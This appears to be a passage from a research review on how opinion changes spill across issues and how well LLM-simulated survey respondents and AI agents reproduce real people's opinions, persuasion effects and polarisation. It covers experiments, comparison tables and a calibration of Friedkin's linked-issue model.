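The experiment's estimate of bias, 0.5, is also the point at which the simulated population changes its behaviour. With no bias, 1,078 simulated people slowly agreed on a moderate position. At 0.4, they all moved quickly to the same extreme. Above 0.5, they could split into two opposed camps, which lasted longer the stronger the bias was. The experiment provides a decent estimate of how people weigh arguments, but a small error in that estimate would reverse the forecast for the public. The true value may well be higher, because the analysis treats any ordinary drift toward the middle as an effect of the arguments.

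In a companion paper, *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments*, Banisch and Shamon (2022) compare the revised model with the spread of opinion in the same survey and conclude that it connects changes in individual opinions to public opinion well. This match is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because several different processes can produce the same spread of answers at one point in time.

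Participants rated all six technologies before and after reading about one of them. The data could therefore be used to test whether arguments about coal changed opinions on wind power, the kind of spillover that Banisch and Olbrich's model predicts, but Banisch and Shamon's analysis covers only the technology that each person read about.

### Language models that answer like partisans

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) tested how well language models that imitate survey respondents reproduce the links between real people's opinions.

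The researchers used three American surveys. The first had 622 respondents and covered the subjects of the op-eds described earlier, plus climate change. The second was the 2024 General Social Survey, from which they used 856 people's answers on issues such as redistribution, guns and abortion. The third asked 1,284 people about federal spending in five areas. The researchers kept half of the data for testing. For each respondent in that half, they gave a model the person's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, and asked it the same questions. They tested two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B, on all three surveys, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol on the first.

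The table shows each statistic for the simulated public divided by the same statistic for the real respondents. A perfect simulation would give ratios of about 1 throughout.

| | Qwen | Gemma | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.6–2.4 | 2.0–3.2 | 4.6 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.4–1.8 | 1.6–1.8 | 2.2 |
| Share of variation that party explains | 2.5–3.2 | 3.2–4.3 | 7.6 |
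| Spread of opinion within each party | 0.8–0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The exaggerated role of party could by itself produce much of the excess correlation. Suppose party explains 5 per cent of the variation in each of two opinions and nothing else connects them. They will correlate at 0.05. If a model triples the share that party explains, the correlation rises to 0.15, and if it multiplies the share by 7.6, the correlation rises to 0.38, so the simulated people are already heavily sorted by party before any chatbot talks to them.

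GPT-6.1-Sol's figures are the most extreme, but they come from a single survey. Unlike the other two models, it also answered all of a person's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent.

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found the same exaggeration in four other models, using different questions from the General Social Survey and values surveys from 63 countries. In one case, political leaning explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67 per cent of the variation in a model's answers. Larger models were no better. None of the four predicted an individual's answer better than a simple table of what people with the same characteristics usually say.

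### Why adding randomness doesn't fix the answers

Researchers can try to make simulated people less predictable by increasing the randomness of the model's answers, telling the model that real people often hold mixed views, or giving each character a life story. Bang and colleagues found that these remedies lower the correlations, but on Qwen mostly by making each character's answers unstable.

Randomness in a model's answers can hide an exaggerated link between issues. Suppose simulated characters' answers on guns and taxes would correlate at 0.40 if each character always gave the same answers, while real people's answers correlate at 0.12. If randomness is added until a character's answers to the same question, asked twice, correlate at only 0.30, the correlation between guns and taxes falls to 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12. A single survey of the characters would then show the same correlation as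 real people's answers, even though the characters have no settled opinions.

When real respondents answered the same questions ten days apart, they switched sides 8 per cent of the time. Characters simulated by Qwen switched 15 to 18 per cent of the time, even with the usual remedies. A simulated experiment that surveyed these characters before and after a conversation would therefore show about twice as many changes of mind as one with real people, even if the conversation had no effect. Making the characters answer consistently brought back the excess correlation, at 1.6 to 1.9 times the human level. Gemma's answers are less random to begin with, and most of the remedies left its correlations far too high.

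Bang and colleagues had more success when they gave the characters lasting differences. They assigned each one a level of interest in politics, a set of values, and particular issues on which it departed from the party line. Characters who rarely followed politics departed on more issues. With further adjustments to keep answers consistent and match each party's overall results, Qwen's correlations between unrelated issues fell to 1.1 times the human level, and its characters were almost as stable as real people. This fits Converse's view that only a minority of voters hold the full package of party positions, though the researchers had to build that view into the characters.

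Simulated people reacted more strongly to persuasion than real people did. The four short messages from a replication of Hopkins and Mummolo's experiment moved real people's views on the spending they were about by an average of 0.10 SD. The same messages moved the views of Gemma's standard characters by 0.45 SD and Qwen's by 0.64 SD. The improved characters' views still moved at least three times as much as real people's.

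Qwen's characters got the pattern roughly right. The effects of the four messages on the five spending areas correlated at 0.85 with the effects on real people. This doesn't show that the simulation's spillover ratio was correct. The ratio would be correct if the simulation had multiplied every real effect by six, even though its persuasion would be far too strong. But a model could also get a high correlation by reacting most to the spending area each message was about, while getting the much smaller effects on other areas wrong.

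### AI agents change their minds too easily

In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (September 2026), Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues reported spillover between the beliefs of AI agents, here language models playing characters in conversation. They used Llama-3.1-8B to play 3,309 characters based on General Social Survey respondents. A second copy of the model identified a belief that the character considered important and tried to strengthen it over 30 turns of conversation. Every five turns, the character answered questions about the belief, such as how important it was and how much money the character would give to support it. The character's answers about a related belief rose along with those about the target belief, while answers about an unimportant belief stayed low.

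The related beliefs were often close to restatements of the original. One pair was "Satisfying jobs make a big difference to overall well-being" and "Meaningful work is essential for mental health and happiness". A character who became passionate about the first would be expected to care about the second. Most of the examples were also about everyday life rather than politics, and the researchers did not compare the results with those from real people. The result shows that a language model can produce spillover, but we can't infer from it whether a conversation about gun laws changes a person's view of taxes.

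Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, measured how far people and a model moved in the same conversations. They recruited 266 Americans to discuss one of 50 controversial topics. GPT-4o argued against each participant's view for at least ten minutes, with or without access to personal information about them, while a control group read a statement against their view. The table shows how much further each side moved in the conversations than in the control group. Movement is measured on a five-point scale and counted in either direction.

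| | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.12 (not significant) | 1.20 |
| Chatbot with personal information | 0.18 (not significant) | 1.46 |

In the ordinary version, the model's stated position moved about ten times as far as the participants' did, usually toward the participant. This comparison can make people seem more stubborn than they were, because the control group also read a counterargument and changed their answers by an average of 0.75 points. The experiment therefore measured how much a conversation adds to the effect of reading. The large British experiments described earlier found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a written message, a difference of roughly 3 points out of 100. That is equivalent to about 0.12 points on this scale, so the two results agree quite well. With just over 80 people per group, Jiang and colleagues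 could not have detected an effect that small.

The model's tendency to give way is harder to dismiss, because similar behaviour appears in groups. In *DEBATE* (2025), Chuang, Tu and colleagues had 2,788 Americans discuss controversial topics in groups of four, then recreated the groups with AI copies of the participants. The copies converged much more than the people had, unless the researchers trained them on human conversations. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025), a review of research with AI agents, describes a debate that mixed people and AI agents, in which the agents changed their views more often than the people did. The human participants were six times as likely to influence one another.

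Telling AI characters to be stubborn may not make them agree less. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) surveyed AI characters about their opinions and then paired them for conversations. When two Gemma characters with opposite views were told to take a firm stance, they ended up agreeing slightly more than other opposed pairs.

The choice of model can determine whether simulated people move closer together or further apart. Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil (2026), in *To Manipulate or Not*, ran 480 AI debates about the causes of climate change. When both sides were GPT-6 Luna, the gap between their positions shrank by 1.26 points on a scale from 0 to 6. When GPT-6 Luna debated Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the gap grew by 0.7 to 0.8 points. A researcher who tested only one of these pairings could easily mistake an effect of the models for evidence about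 how people behave.

### Putting measured spillover into the linked-issue model

The human experiments can be turned into settings for Friedkin's linked-issue model, at least roughly. If a person gives half the weight to their starting view and issue 2 takes a share $c$ of its value from issue 1, the earlier formula for the spillover ratio simplifies to

$$R=\frac{c}{1+c},\qquad\text{so}\qquad c=\frac{R}{1-R}$$

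A modeller needs a link of about 0.014 to reproduce the 1.4 per cent ratio from the op-ed experiments, and about 0.39 to reproduce the 28 per cent ratio from the conspiracy experiment. Picking 0.5 because it is a round number gives a ratio of 33 per cent, which is a reasonable guess for two conspiracy theories but more than twenty times too high for railways and Wall Street.

The next table shows what these settings imply for sorting. The third column shows the result without a chatbot, when opinions on two issues start with a correlation of 0.30 and the link between them acts until everyone's opinions settle. In the last column, opinions have already settled at a correlation of 0.30. A chatbot then pushes everyone 0.1 SD further in the direction they already lean on issue 1, and the change spills over to issue 2 at the given ratio.

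| Link strength | Spillover ratio | Correlation after the link has acted | Correlation after the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30 | 0.300 |
| 0.014 (op-eds) | 1.4% | 0.31 | 0.301 |
| 0.064 (top of the op-eds' 95% interval) | 6% | 0.36 | 0.304 |
| 0.39 (conspiracy theories) | 28% | 0.59 | 0.321 |
| 0.5 (round number) | 33% | 0.64 | 0.324 |

The model more than doubles the correlation before the chatbot does anything if the link is 0.5, but leaves the public almost unchanged if the link is 0.014. The smaller figure is the better guide to whether society will divide into two camps, because that depends on opinions lining up across distant issues such as abortion and taxes. Closely related issues have stronger links, but opinions on them already tend to go together. Weak links don't limit sorting that happens without spillover, which an assistant could cause by arguing for each party's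 position on every issue.

The calibration assumes that the measured ratios are final, although spillover could still have been building up when the researchers asked their questions. It also assumes that people give half weight to their starting views, a figure nobody has measured in these experiments. A person less attached to their starting view would need an even weaker link to produce the same ratio.

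AI agents differ most from the person in the example on that second assumption. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fitted the single-issue version of Friedkin's model to groups of five AI agents, who spent 20 rounds discussing the character of a fictional man called Noah. Depending on the language model, the agents gave only 2 to 18 per cent of the weight to their starting view. In the linked-issue model, agents like these would turn the op-eds' tiny link of 0.014 into a spillover ratio of between 6 and 40 per cent. Agents might hold on to political views more firmly, since these ones were told to combine other people's messages with their own opinions and were discussing a topic with little at stake. Still, a simulation with the right links between issues could greatly exaggerate spillover if its agents are too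 easily persuaded.

### Could small effects add up?

Modellers can reasonably reply that most experiments last minutes, while people hear about politics for years and pass on what they hear. Banisch and Shamon compare public opinion to a traffic jam, which nobody could predict by studying one driver at a time. In the latte example, an initial difference of four percentage points grew into almost perfect sorting, although an experiment on any one coffee drinker would have found very little.

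Repeated conversations add less than one might expect because people forget. Suppose a monthly conversation moves someone 10 points and 40 per cent of the effect survives each month, about the share that remained after a month in the British experiments. The total effect would level off at about 17 points, however many years the conversations continued. At a spillover ratio of 1.4 per cent, the effect on a distant issue would be about a quarter of a point. The limit would be higher if the effect that remained after the first month then lasted, as effects on conspiracy beliefs seem to.

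Real people may also respond less to repeated messages, whereas most simulations give every exposure the same strength. In Takács and colleagues' second experiment, students saw their partner's opinion and then received a persuasive message from the same partner. The message changed the students' opinions far less than seeing the partner's opinion had. But both exposures came from the same person within minutes, and a new argument from a friend a month later might have more effect.

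The argument about networks is the stronger part of the reply. In Friedkin's model, suppose people give half the weight to their starting view and half to the average opinion of their contacts. If a chatbot pushes one person by 1 point, that person's opinion moves by about 1 point, because their contacts' opinions hardly change. If it pushes everybody by 1 point, each person is also influenced by the change in their contacts, and opinions move by 2 points in total. An experiment that persuades scattered individuals would miss half of that effect. Some field experiments on social media ran for months, which partly addresses the complaint about time, but they also changed only individuals' feeds. To test the network argument, researchers would have to randomly assign whole groups of friends or whole towns.

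### What real users do that simulated ones don't

Real users choose what to read, so a supporter of wind power can skip the arguments against it. Takács and colleagues deliberately prevented this kind of choice, and Banisch and Shamon showed their participants all 14 arguments. When Banisch and Shamon let simulated people prefer to interact with others like themselves, lasting camps formed at weaker levels of bias. Experiments may therefore underestimate polarisation in this respect. Many people also choose to avoid politics altogether.

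Forgetting works differently in people and language models. When Seckin and colleagues questioned a character after 30 turns, the model still had the whole conversation in its input. A person who talks to a chatbot for ten minutes may remember one or two points a few days later. For any spillover to happen then, they would have to recall those points while thinking about a different issue.

A real user who distrusts a chatbot can leave the conversation, but simulated people stay for every round, and nobody warns them that the other speaker may be biased. When DiGiuseppe and Robison warned people that ChatGPT might be biased, it persuaded them about a quarter less.

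Finally, many real users aren't very interested in politics. Every agent in a typical simulation has an opinion on every issue and updates it in every round, whereas many voters have barely thought about issues such as railway funding. Bang and colleagues' characters became more realistic when 40 per cent of them rarely followed politics. However, the op-ed study's results for congressional staff and journalists suggest that interest in politics may not increase spillover.
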